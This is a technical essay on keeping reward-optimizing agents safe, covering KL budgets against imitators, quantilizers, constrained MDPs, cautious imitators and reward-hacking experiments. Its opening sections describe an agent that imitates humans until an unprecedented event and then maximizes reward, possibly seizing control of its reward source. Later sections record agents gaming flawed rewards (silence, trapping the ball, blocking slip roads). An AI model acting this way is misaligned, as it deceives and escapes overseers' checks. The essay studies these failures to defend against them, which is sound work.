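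The robot has one long life with no resets. Couriers choose the first k actions and the robot chooses the rest. A single KL budget must hold for every possible sequence of observations. The stated objective is a utility function U that scores each complete history between 0 and 1. The paper assumes this objective is imperfect and that nearly maximal scores are dangerous. For example, a very capable agent that maximizes its total reward might do best by seizing control of whatever issues the rewards and stopping people from interfering.

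### A switch that the data can't rule out

Any program on the imitator's list can be modified to behave as before until the millionth parcel, then maximize the stated reward. The original and modified programs make identical predictions until that parcel arrives, so earlier recordings cannot change their relative weights. If the modification adds Δ bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.

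The same is true of every program on the list. When the millionth parcel arrives, at least a share 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore belongs to programs that predict reward maximization. Write ξ for the imitator and π* for the policy in the added instruction. For every sequence of later actions,

ξ(actions) ≥ 2^−Δ · π*(actions).

The log of the density ratio therefore never exceeds Δ · log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. The paper's Theorem 1 puts this in general form. Let E be an event that happens for the first time now, let h be the history so far, and let v be any score below the best achievable one. Then some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

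KL(π ‖ ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h))] / log 2.

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and d is a constant that accounts for the code that searches for a policy. The bound includes K(v · ξ(h)) because the search needs a way to test whether a policy is good enough, and v can be chosen to keep this term small. The printed bound divides by log 2, but the proof supports a tighter bound that multiplies by log 2. Both scores are expected values under the imitator's own predictions of the world.

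The bound doesn't grow with the robot's remaining lifetime, and it is no stricter when the couriers are careful. By the chain rule, copying the imitator uses none of the budget, so the robot can behave like a courier for years, wait for a simple event that has never happened before, and then start maximizing.

The paper calls d small but gives no figure for it. If the added instruction takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, the switch uses at most 693 nats. An owner who allows 0.01 nats per action would grant 10,000 nats over a million actions, far more than enough for the switch. With a lifetime budget of ten nats, however, the theorem proves a failure only if the instruction fits into 14 bits, less than two characters, so a tight lifetime budget may still work.

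### Why more data barely helps

More recordings of couriers make the imitator more accurate, but they don't make a larger budget safe, because the number of recorded actions, k, doesn't appear in the bound. More data only means that some of the simple events have already happened. Once the recordings include a millionth parcel, the robot has to wait for another event, such as the billionth, and "a billion" takes hardly more code to specify than "a million". The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

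This result counts events at any future time. A robot that operates for only ten years may never deliver a billionth parcel, so the new events it does encounter could take longer to describe. But new events are common even without milestones like this. The paper gives the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Goals often generalize to new situations better than habits do, so an unfamiliar situation does not always confuse the optimizer as much as the imitator. In a building unlike any in the recordings, the robot can still measure how quickly a parcel arrives, even if it can learn little from the recordings about where a courier would leave it.

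Replacing KL divergence with total variation makes the problem worse, even if the base policy is the couriers' own behavior. Moving 10% of the probability uses 0.1 of a total variation budget wherever that probability goes, so the robot moves it all to the best option. Any action the robot takes more often than the base policy does must be optimal for the stated objective (Theorem 2 of the paper). With a total variation limit of 0.1 on whole rounds, the robot could block the fire exit on one morning in ten even if no courier ever would, whereas a finite KL budget rules this out.

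### The teacher who said nothing

The paper tests part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent writes the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the base model writes the student's. A second model scores each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounds, and that score is the agent's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The base model also serves as the imitator, and the agent may diverge from it by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

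The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers commonly do. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built the budget into the network, which mixes the agent's choices with the base model's so that the total divergence stays within the budget.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Empty lines are so short that many fit into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, the base model gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget trying to switch to silence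 and only partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent in about 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent in about 89%. It chose the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in about 82%.

The researchers retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the budget per token, but the share of empty lines stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit, so a low average divergence per token provides little reassurance.

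A divergence of ten nats can make a one-in-22,000 event certain, but the paper considers it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If that is right, the agent is probably more than ten nats from the human writers while staying within ten nats of the model that imitates them. This is a guess, because nobody counted such conversations. Language models also tend to continue any repetition in their input, so the model could give continued silence a high probability without any careful reasoning about what a human might do.

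According to the paper, both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence is simple regardless of how much reward it earns, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. The agent also didn't have to wait for an unprecedented event. A teacher ignoring a student is unpleasant but far from catastrophic.

### An imitator that asks for help

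The proposed remedy uses a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021). It ranks the programs by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the programs above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these programs gives. The results usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person it imitates to choose. With two programs left, this could look as follows:

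| | Hold the lift | Wedge the fire door | Call the lift for each trip | Ask a courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 5% | 1% | 94% | – |
| Second program | 10% | 0% | 90% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 5% | 0% | 90% | 5% |

If the cautious imitator keeps the program that correctly describes the couriers, it never gives an action a higher probability than the couriers do. A policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the couriers, so a budget of ten nats relative to the imitator also keeps the policy within ten nats of the couriers. The imitator keeps the correct program forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the program's starting weight.

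The drawback for the owner is that the robot interrupts to ask for help. In the table, a robot that never asks uses at least log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, of its budget on every action, because the imitator's probabilities add up to only 95%. If the programs disagree completely, a policy that always acts exceeds any finite budget, so the robot must be free to stop and ask.

Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubed probability of asking at each step, summed over all time, has a finite expected value. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible programs. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. The proved limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be informative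 about those runs. The proof also covers only an imitator that acts alone. An optimizer may steer towards situations where the programs disagree more, and so need more help.

Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a language model. The exact method has to track far too many programs, and it assumes that one of them describes the demonstrator perfectly. The owner also has to choose α well below the true program's starting weight without knowing that weight. One could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls this a possible first step, but warns against relying on it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Even a perfect version would limit how far the agent can surpass the people it imitates.

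### Which parts need an ideal imitator

The gap between imitator and couriers can arise with any model that leaves some probability on things people never do, including ordinary language models, and not only with Solomonoff induction. The result about unprecedented events needs much stronger assumptions, because the imitator's list has to include the switching programs and their weights can't be too small. An imitator that assumes the couriers' frequencies never change has no such programs on its list, but it will also fail to detect real changes in the couriers' habits.

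Trained networks lie somewhere in between, and there is no theorem on how much weight they give to a sudden switch. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* defends the study of AIXI, an idealized agent that plans with Solomonoff induction, but accepts that results about it will hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all.

Recent measurements suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model most where its predictions are uncertain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a reasoning model with its base model on 60 competition mathematics problems. The base model's confidence alone identified the tenth of positions where the two models diverged most. Given one of these positions and one other, both chosen at random, the best confidence measure picked out the more divergent one up to 98% of the time. This fits the claim that an optimizer exploits the imitator's uncertainty. But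 the changes could simply be improvements in the mathematics, and a trained model has less room to differ without a large penalty where its base model is almost certain.

### Does a density-ratio cap help?

The inequality in the proof limits the density ratio of every action sequence to 2^Δ, not just the average of the ratio's logarithm. A robot with a density-ratio cap of 2^Δ relative to the same imitator could therefore also follow the nearly optimal policy, and a quantilizer over whole policies with q = 2^−Δ could do about as well. The paper doesn't mention this consequence.

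But no sensible owner would set the cap that high. If Δ is 1,000 bits, the cap is about 10³⁰¹. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, which corresponds to 3.3 bits. That is far too few for the added instruction, so the theorem doesn't show that this quantilizer fails.

The 0.1-quantilizer still has a problem, because its harm is now limited to ten times the imitator's harm, not the couriers'. If the couriers never wedge the fire door but the imitator would do so once in 10,000 mornings, the quantilizer may do so once in 1,000. The owner must therefore establish that the imitator does little harm on average, and records of careful couriers don't prove that. The cautious imitator would solve this problem too. Since its probabilities never exceed the couriers', a cap of 10 relative to it is also a cap of 10 relative to them.

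### Other ways to ask for help

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an agent can ask a mentor what to do. Instead of relying on a list of programs, the paper assumes that the mentor's choice in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. A robot could then reuse a courier's advice in the flat next door but would ask again in an unfamiliar building. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) adds guarantees about reward, but its bound gets exponentially worse as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows, which would be a serious obstacle for a robot that steers by camera.

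AIXI Labs, a new research organization, plans to develop practical versions of Cohen's cautious agents for systems based on language models. This will need new machine learning research, according to its announcement. One commenter doubts that current training methods lead towards agents like AIXI, because developers use rewards to shape behaviour and adjust the rewards when the behaviour is wrong. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests a simpler start: detect when an input differs from the training data and make the agent more pessimistic there. The courier robot would then ask for help on the first morning that looks unlike the recordings, provided that the detector recognizes the difference.

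## The guarantees compared on one worked example

Each guarantee so far came with its own example, which makes the guarantees hard to compare. Suppose the robot carries out one of three plans each morning, and the plan determines everything that matters about the episode.

| Plan | What the robot does | Couriers' probability | Reward | Stated cost | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calls the lift for each trip | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
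| B | Holds the lift | 9% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | Wedges the fire door | 1% | 10 | 0 | 100 |

The owner knows everything in this table except the last column. The budget for stated cost is 0.5 per episode. The couriers are the base policy, and their expected hidden cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The owner trusts them to do no more harm than that, but doesn't know that plan C causes all of it.

### What each method chooses

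| Method | A | B | C | Reward | Stated cost | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the couriers | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.27 | 0.09 | 1 |
| CMDP with a budget of 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| CMDP with an allowance of 100 on every cost | – | – | – | No policy | – | – |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 90% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Chi-squared limit of 9 | 20% | 54% | 26% | 4.4 | 0.54 | 26 |
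| KL budget of 2.3 nats | 28% | 9% | 63% | 6.9 | 0.09 | 63 |
| Cost budget and density-ratio cap of 10 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.5 | 10 |

Plan C has the highest reward and no stated cost, so it is always the optimal plan in the CMDP. The robot uses none of its budget. The best policy leaves budget unused only if the limit doesn't reduce the reward it can get, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves, so an owner could be mistaken in reading the unused budget as caution.

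Solving the CMDP finds plan C at once because it compares all the plans. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how the same failure grows with the amount of search in systems that draw N answers from a language model, discard those that a safety model rejects, and return the highest-scoring answer left. A robot could do the same with plans drawn from the couriers' behaviour, discarding any with a stated cost. It would choose plan C if at least one of the N draws was plan C. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 10% for 10 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

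In Wachi and colleagues' own toy problem, the harmful answers have a lower true reward than the safe ones, but their estimated rewards are much noisier. Only 1% of all answers are both harmful and acceptable to the safety model. When the safety model accepts at least one answer, increasing the number of draws from one to 8,192 raises the chance that the system returns a harmful answer from about 2.3% to 99.96%. The average true reward of the returned answers falls from 0.786 to 0.2. Wachi and colleagues also prove that this can happen however small the average errors of the safety and reward models are, as long as the system draws enough answers.

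Allowing for errors in the stated costs doesn't help if the allowance is the same for every plan. With an allowance of up to 0.5, plan C still fits the budget and the robot always chooses it. With any larger allowance, all three plans are over budget. Carey points out more generally that no strategy can guarantee good performance against an unlimited set of hidden rewards.

An owner who can vouch for plans A and B does much better. If only plan C gets the allowance of 100, the robot holds the lift in half of the episodes and calls it in the other half. It earns 2 on average and has no hidden cost, but the owner has to know which plan to suspect.

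The 0.1-quantilizer chooses plans B and C ten times as often as the couriers do and never chooses plan A. Its hidden cost is ten times the couriers', the maximum the guarantee allows. Its stated cost is 0.9, almost twice the budget, because the quantilizer never uses the stated cost.

The quantilizer's KL divergence from the couriers is log 10, or 2.3 nats. An agent that may choose any policy within that KL budget earns almost twice as much reward, but it chooses plan C in 63% of episodes. No policy within the budget can choose plan C in more than 64% of episodes, so the agent comes close to the worst case just by pursuing reward.

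The chi-squared limit also matches the quantilizer's own divergence, and it gives a result between the other two. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound that applies here. If the base policy does something harmful with probability κ, a policy with chi-squared divergence χ² does it with probability at most

κ + √(χ² · κ · (1 − κ)).

For κ = 0.01 and χ² = 9, this is 31%, and the best policy reaches 26%.

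### What each guarantee requires

In the next table, T is the number of steps in an episode and d is the cost budget. The last column shows how far the reward in the three-plan example falls below the highest possible reward of 10.

| Method | What the owner must know | What it limits | How the limit depends on T | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | The true cost function | Stated cost | Stays at d, but true cost can reach d + εT if each step's cost is understated by up to ε | 0 |
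| Cost budget with a uniform allowance | The largest possible error in any cost | True cost | Stays at d, but the allowance per step can't exceed d/T | No policy |
| 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes | The base policy and its average harm | Every non-negative cost | 10 times the base policy's harm per episode, which usually grows with T | 6.3 |
| 0.1-quantilizer at every step | The same | Every non-negative cost | Up to 10^T times the base policy's harm, or 10 times if steps are independent and harm adds up | 6.3 |
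| KL budget for the episode | The base policy and how quickly its large costs become rare | The probability of any event, and average cost if large costs are rare enough | The budget stays fixed, but the base policy's own harm may grow | 3.1 |
| Cost budget and density-ratio cap | The base policy and its average harm, plus whatever costs the owner can list | Stated cost and every non-negative cost | As for the cost budget and for the quantilizer | 7.1 |

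The two quantilizers are identical when an episode contains one choice. To see how they differ, suppose the robot chooses among the three plans ten times per episode, and each use of plan C adds 100 to the hidden cost.

| Method | Reward over ten choices | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the couriers | 12.7 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer over whole episodes | 20.9 | 100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer at every choice | 37 | 100 |
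| KL budget of 2.3 nats for the episode | 24.1 | 127 |
| CMDP | 100 | 1,000 |

Quantilizing each choice separately is better here. Both quantilizers do ten times as much harm as the couriers, but the per-choice quantilizer earns much more. Choosing separately is better only because the choices are independent and the harm adds up across them. If the harm came only from choosing plan C ten times in a row, the couriers would cause it with probability 10⁻²⁰, the whole-episode quantilizer with probability at most 10⁻¹⁹, and the per-choice quantilizer with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

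The KL budget looks much better over ten choices than over one. The agent does about 13 times as much harm as the couriers, down from 63 times, because the same 2.3 nats have to cover ten decisions. However, this improvement depends on the rewards. If a faulty sensor gave an enormous reward for using plan C ten times in a row, the agent could do that in about 5% of episodes without exceeding its budget.

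### If the base policy is costly

With a single choice again, suppose the couriers are less careful than the owner thinks. They choose plan A 81% of the time, plan B 9% and plan C 10%, so their expected hidden cost is 10.

Plan C alone now makes up the top tenth of the couriers' choices, so the 0.1-quantilizer always chooses it. The KL agent does too, because always choosing plan C takes exactly 2.3 nats. Both have a hidden cost of 100, like the CMDP. The quantilizer's guarantee still holds, since 100 is ten times the couriers' average hidden cost of 10, but an owner who believed the average was 1 would have expected a hidden cost of at most 10.

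Raising q reduces the hidden cost. At q = 0.5, the quantilizer chooses plan C 20% of the time, earns 3.16 and has a hidden cost of 20. At q = 1, it copies the couriers and has a hidden cost of 10. Always calling the lift would earn 1 with no hidden cost, but no value of q produces that policy, because every quantilizer gives some probability to the plan with the highest reward.

Even if the couriers are careful, a learned base policy can cause the same problem by giving plan C a higher probability than they do, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* warns.

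Staying close to a base policy can also be riskier than maximizing. If plan C earned nothing, the CMDP would never choose it, but a robot that copied the original couriers would still choose it in one episode out of 100. Wachi and colleagues warn that limiting divergence from the base policy doesn't make a system safer for every reward function. It helps when the reward favours the harmful options.

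### If the stated cost is correct

Now suppose the owner learns about the fire door and writes down a cost of 100 for plan C. The couriers again choose plan C 1% of the time. With a budget of 0.5, the CMDP chooses plans A and B each half the time. It earns 2 and its true cost is 0.5.

The couriers earn 1.27 and have a true cost of 1.09, so the CMDP does better on both counts. The 0.1-quantilizer still earns 3.7, but its true cost is 10.9, almost 22 times the budget. The KL agent earns 6.9 at a cost of about 63. No choice of q would bring a quantilizer within budget, because even at q = 1 it chooses plan C 1% of the time.

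The CMDP can succeed without an accurate cost for plan C. Holding the lift gains 2 over plan A per unit of cost. If plan C's stated cost is x, it gains 9/x per unit, which is less than 2 when x exceeds 4.5. An owner who guessed a cost of 5 instead of 100 would therefore get the same policy as one who knew the true cost.

A guess below 4.5 leads to a very different policy. With a stated cost of 1, the robot wedges the fire door half the time and has a hidden cost of at least 49. With a stated cost of 0.5 or less, it always wedges the door. The threshold depends on the other plans' rewards, so the owner can't generally rely on a rough guess. But recognizing a harm and giving it a cautiously high cost may be enough.

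A quantilizer needs a careful base policy to do as well. The 0.1-quantilizer would keep its hidden cost within 0.5 only if the couriers chose plan C in at most one episode out of 2,000. A cost budget is therefore better when the owner can list the serious harms, especially if the couriers also cause some of them. A quantilizer is better when the owner can't list the harms but the couriers very rarely cause them.

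### Using both limits

An owner who has a partial list of harms and a fairly careful base policy can use both. Write p_A, p_B and p_C for the probabilities of the three plans. In the original example, the robot's problem is to

maximize p_A + 3p_B + 10p_C subject to

- p_B ≤ 0.5, the cost budget
- p_A ≤ 9, p_B ≤ 0.9 and p_C ≤ 0.1, the density-ratio cap
- p_A + p_B + p_C = 1, with no negative probabilities.

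The constraints are all linear in the same three numbers, so this is a small linear program. The robot uses plan C as often as the cap allows, plan B as often as the budget allows, and plan A the remaining 40% of the time. This mix has the same hidden cost as the quantilizer and earns 0.8 less, because it also stays within the limit on holding the lift.

The Lagrange multipliers measure how much reward the robot would gain if each limit were loosened slightly. Allowing one more unit of stated cost would add 2 to the reward, since the robot could replace plan A with plan B. Each extra percentage point allowed for plan C would add 0.09 to the reward and 1 to the hidden cost, but the owner would see only the gain in reward.

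The cap also prevents a side effect seen in an earlier example, where reducing the budget for blocked lift time led the robot to wedge the fire door more often. With both limits, reducing the budget from 0.5 to zero leaves plan C at 10%. The robot has to replace plan B with plan A, and its reward falls from 2.9 to 1.9.

If the stated cost is right, the combined policy keeps the true cost within 0.5. Here it is identical to the CMDP's policy, so the cap doesn't reduce the reward. If the stated cost misses a harm that the couriers seldom cause, the cap still limits the damage. The owner loses both protections only if the cost function omits a harm that the couriers often cause. For example, if they choose plan C 10% of the time and its stated cost is zero, the combined policy chooses it every time.

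The two limits can also conflict. The robot may hold the lift in at most half of its episodes, so it must choose plan A or C in at least half. The cap lets it choose them at most ten times as often as the couriers do, so it can meet both limits only if the couriers choose A or C at least 5% of the time. If the couriers hold the lift in 96% of episodes, the robot can choose A or C in at most 40%, and no policy meets both limits. The limits can't conflict if the couriers themselves stay within the cost budget, because the robot can then copy them.

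The owner should measure the cap against everything the couriers do, including plans that the cost budget would discourage. Wachi and colleagues instead discard the answers that the safety model rejects, then measure divergence from the rest. In their toy problem, the safety model rejects 60% of all answers, which raises the harmful share from 1% to 2.5%. In the three-plan example, discarding plan B raises plan C's share from 1% to 1.1%, so a cap of 10 would allow plan C 11% of the time. A stricter safety model can therefore leave a more dangerous set of options if it rejects mostly harmless ones.

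Pairing the cost budget with the KL budget changes nothing in this example. The KL agent holds the lift only 9% of the time, which is well within the cost budget, so it still wedges the door in 63% of episodes.

For longer tasks, the owner can apply both the cost budget and quantilal control's cap on state visits to the occupancy measure. Cumulative cost is linear in this measure, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes, and so is the cap. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the occupancy measures that meet added linear safety constraints still form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, so both limits fit into one linear program. The cap then covers only harms that add up over the recorded states.

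To cover whole episodes, the robot can again choose among 200 recorded couriers. A density-ratio cap of 10 then limits each courier's weight to 5%, and the cost budget limits the weighted average of their stated costs. Both limits are linear in the 200 weights, however long the episodes are.

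## Experiments in simulated environments

The guarantees so far assume that the agent finds the best policy, or that the owner knows the exact probabilities of the base policy. Neither assumption holds when a neural network learns from practice episodes, so researchers also test these methods in simulators. Some researchers give the algorithm the same cost function they later score it with, and check whether it stays within budget. Others train the agent on a flawed objective and score it on the true one, which the agent never sees.

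### Keeping to a stated budget

Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2019, is a common test of whether an algorithm stays within its budget. In PointGoal1, a robot must reach a goal and incurs a cost whenever it is in an unsafe region. In PointButton1, it must press buttons in the right order and incurs costs for pressing the wrong one or running into hazards.

Mani and colleagues used both tasks in 2026, with a budget of 10 per episode. They took four older algorithms and ran each with and without a modification of their own:

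- CPO (2017), which forecasts the cost of each update before making it
- PID-Lagrangian (2020), which uses a controller to set the Lagrange multiplier
- CRPO (2021), which alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost
- Sauté RL (2022), which adds the remaining budget to the state

The second algorithm uses a PID controller to reduce the oscillations of ordinary Lagrangian training, which bases the multiplier λ only on the sum of past violations. The controller adds a term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. In the lift example, the penalty for blocking the lift would start to fall as soon as the robot held the lift less often. It would also rise early if the robot suddenly got better at its task, which is when the Lagrangian method lagged behind in the 2017 CPO experiments.

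Mani and colleagues measured the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so a budget of 10 corresponds to a rate of 0.01. The rate includes costs from the poorly performing policies at the start of training, so it reflects how safely an algorithm learns more than whether its final policy meets the limit.

Sauté RL had the lowest cost rate of the original algorithms on PointGoal1 over five runs of 10 million steps, each with a different random seed. PID-Lagrangian still needed tuning despite its controller, because its balance between reward and cost depended on the starting value of λ.

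The modification, SHAPO, makes training more pessimistic. It finds a small change that would make the current policy worse, works out how to improve that worse policy, and applies the same improvement to the current one. As a result, the agent learns more from a rare accident than from a rare success. In the paper's simplified example, an action three standard deviations from the average produces an update about 30% larger than usual if the action turned out badly, and about 24% smaller if it turned out well.

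SHAPO improved reward, safety or both for every algorithm the researchers tried. They also trained four-legged and two-legged robots to run without falling, counting any fall as a violation. In the four-legged task, only the SHAPO versions consistently lowered the 95th percentile of episode cost, although the original algorithms also reduced the average. However, the researchers tuned two extra settings for SHAPO and left the original algorithms' settings unchanged, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning.

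### The same budget in a changed simulator

An agent that meets its budget in training may exceed it when its environment changes. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* by altering the simulator's physics after training. Their tasks included balancing a pole on a cart and walking on two legs, and the altered versions had, for example, a heavier pole or a walker with longer thighs. In the tasks they describe in detail, the limit on average cost per step was about 0.1.

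Researchers trained ordinary constrained agents until they met their limits, then changed the simulator by increasing amounts. The more the simulator differed from the original, the more the agents exceeded their limits and the less reward they earned.

The robust agents estimated the worst case over three altered versions during training. The researchers then tested all the agents on alterations that none of them had trained on, nine for most tasks. The next table gives averages over six tasks and five seeds for one of the two learning algorithms. The maximum reward is 1,000.

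| What the agent was robust about | Reward | Cost per step above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 |
| Reward | 708 | 0.17 |
| Cost | 684 | 0.11 |
| Reward and cost | 734 | 0.10 |

With a limit of 0.1, the ordinary agent's average cost would be 0.28, and the most robust agent's would still be twice the limit. Robustness about reward alone barely reduced the violations. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 in the last column, but the second learning algorithm showed the same pattern.

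In a walking task with altered thighs, the ordinary agent's Lagrange multiplier quickly fell to zero during training because the agent met its limit in the original simulator. The multiplier therefore did not indicate that the agent would break the limit with different legs. The cost-robust agents stayed so far below the limit that the researchers thought these agents might be too cautious.

Both sets of experiments used the same cost to train the agent and to evaluate it. A perfect score would show that the algorithm keeps to its limit on that cost, but not that the cost covers every harm. If the courier robot's cost covered only blocking the lift, the robot could get a perfect score while regularly blocking the fire door.

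### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks where the stated reward differs from the true one. Conventional reinforcement learning agents exploited the stated reward in all three.

| Task | Stated reward | True reward | Human episodes | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
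| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The stated rewards were sensible for human play. In Hopper, for example, human players who leaned further forward also tended to do better. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human episodes by stated reward, kept the top fraction q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01), and trained a network to copy those episodes. An imitator was trained to copy all the episodes. Each agent was trained with five seeds.

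All twelve quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizer, but only one, the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" overstates these results. The methods description also mentions no q below 0.125, although the most successful quantilizer used 0.01.

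A shortage of data may explain some of the failures. The top 1% of episodes was about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and only four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't consistently raise the stated reward, so the networks probably failed to reproduce the episodes they were supposed to copy. Video Pinball was also the only task for which the quantilizer had a guarantee.

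These agents also differ from the quantilizer in the proof. Carey points out that the network only approximates the right distribution and that the recordings are only a sample of human behaviour. The agents also copied the best episodes, some of which may have been lucky. As in the earlier example with the side gates, copying the choices from lucky episodes can raise the probability of an unlucky episode by much more than a factor of 1/q. In Hopper, the agent averaged the predicted movements instead of drawing one at random, which can produce movements that no player would make.

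The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether the 1/q bound holds in practice. But it shows that copying people, with or without selection, can avoid failures that an optimizer easily finds.

### When the stated reward is a reasonable guide

Laidlaw and colleagues call a stated reward a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This correlation makes a flawed reward look acceptable to its designer. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

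This definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in states that the base policy rarely visits, but even a rare disaster can violate it. In the three-plan example, the couriers wedge the fire door in 1% of episodes. If the true reward is the stated reward minus the hidden cost, the correlation is −0.80, because wedging the door has the highest stated reward and by far the lowest true reward. The correlation is positive only if the couriers wedge the door less than about once in 2,500 episodes. If they wedge it once in 10,000 episodes, the correlation is 0.40.

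To get a guarantee, rescale both rewards so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one under the base policy. Write G for the agent's gain in stated reward over the base policy and G* for its gain in true reward, both on this scale. The theorem is

G* ≥ [ G − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ] / r,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the two policies, normalized to add up to one. The agent must not visit any state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

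The bound follows from writing the stated reward as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. The error has mean zero and standard deviation one, so changing the policy can raise its mean by at most √χ², by the variance bound for chi-squared divergence. The rest of G must come from the true reward.

Suppose χ² is 1, which limits G to 1. With r = 0.8, a gain of 0.9 in stated reward guarantees a gain of 0.375 in true reward. A gain of 0.5 guarantees no improvement in true reward, because errors could explain all of it. With r = 0.5, G would have to exceed 0.87 to guarantee any improvement. The agent therefore has to achieve most of the gain in stated reward that its divergence allows before the owner can be sure that true reward has improved.

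### Penalties on actions and on occupancy

The bound suggests maximizing the stated reward minus a multiple of √χ². This differs in two ways from the usual KL penalty on actions.

A penalty on occupancy compares which states the agent's policy and the base policy reach, as well as what they do in each state. In a simulator of people with diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy can look almost identical to it in every state, but over time the small differences push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The penalty detects this because the agent spends its time in states that the base policy rarely reaches.

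The chi-squared divergence also penalizes unusual behaviour more heavily than the KL divergence does. If the agent visits a state-action pair 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, each visit adds 999 to the chi-squared divergence but only about 6.9 to the KL divergence.

Nobody can calculate these visit frequencies exactly in a large simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. If the network can do so with confidence, the density ratio is far from one. They estimate the ratio from the network's output and use the estimate to adjust the agent's reward.

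They tested this on several tasks with a flawed stated reward:

- In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars should reduce everyone's travel time, but their reward depends on average speed. Without a penalty, they learn to block the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway can go faster.
- In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and its reward omits the political cost.
- In the glucose task, the agent doses insulin, and its reward emphasizes the price of insulin instead of the patient's health.
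- In the language task, a small reward model scores the answers during training and a larger one serves as the true reward.

The next table gives the median true reward over five seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
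| Stated reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Optimizing without a penalty produced policies much worse than the base policy on every task. In the glucose task, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the action penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11%.

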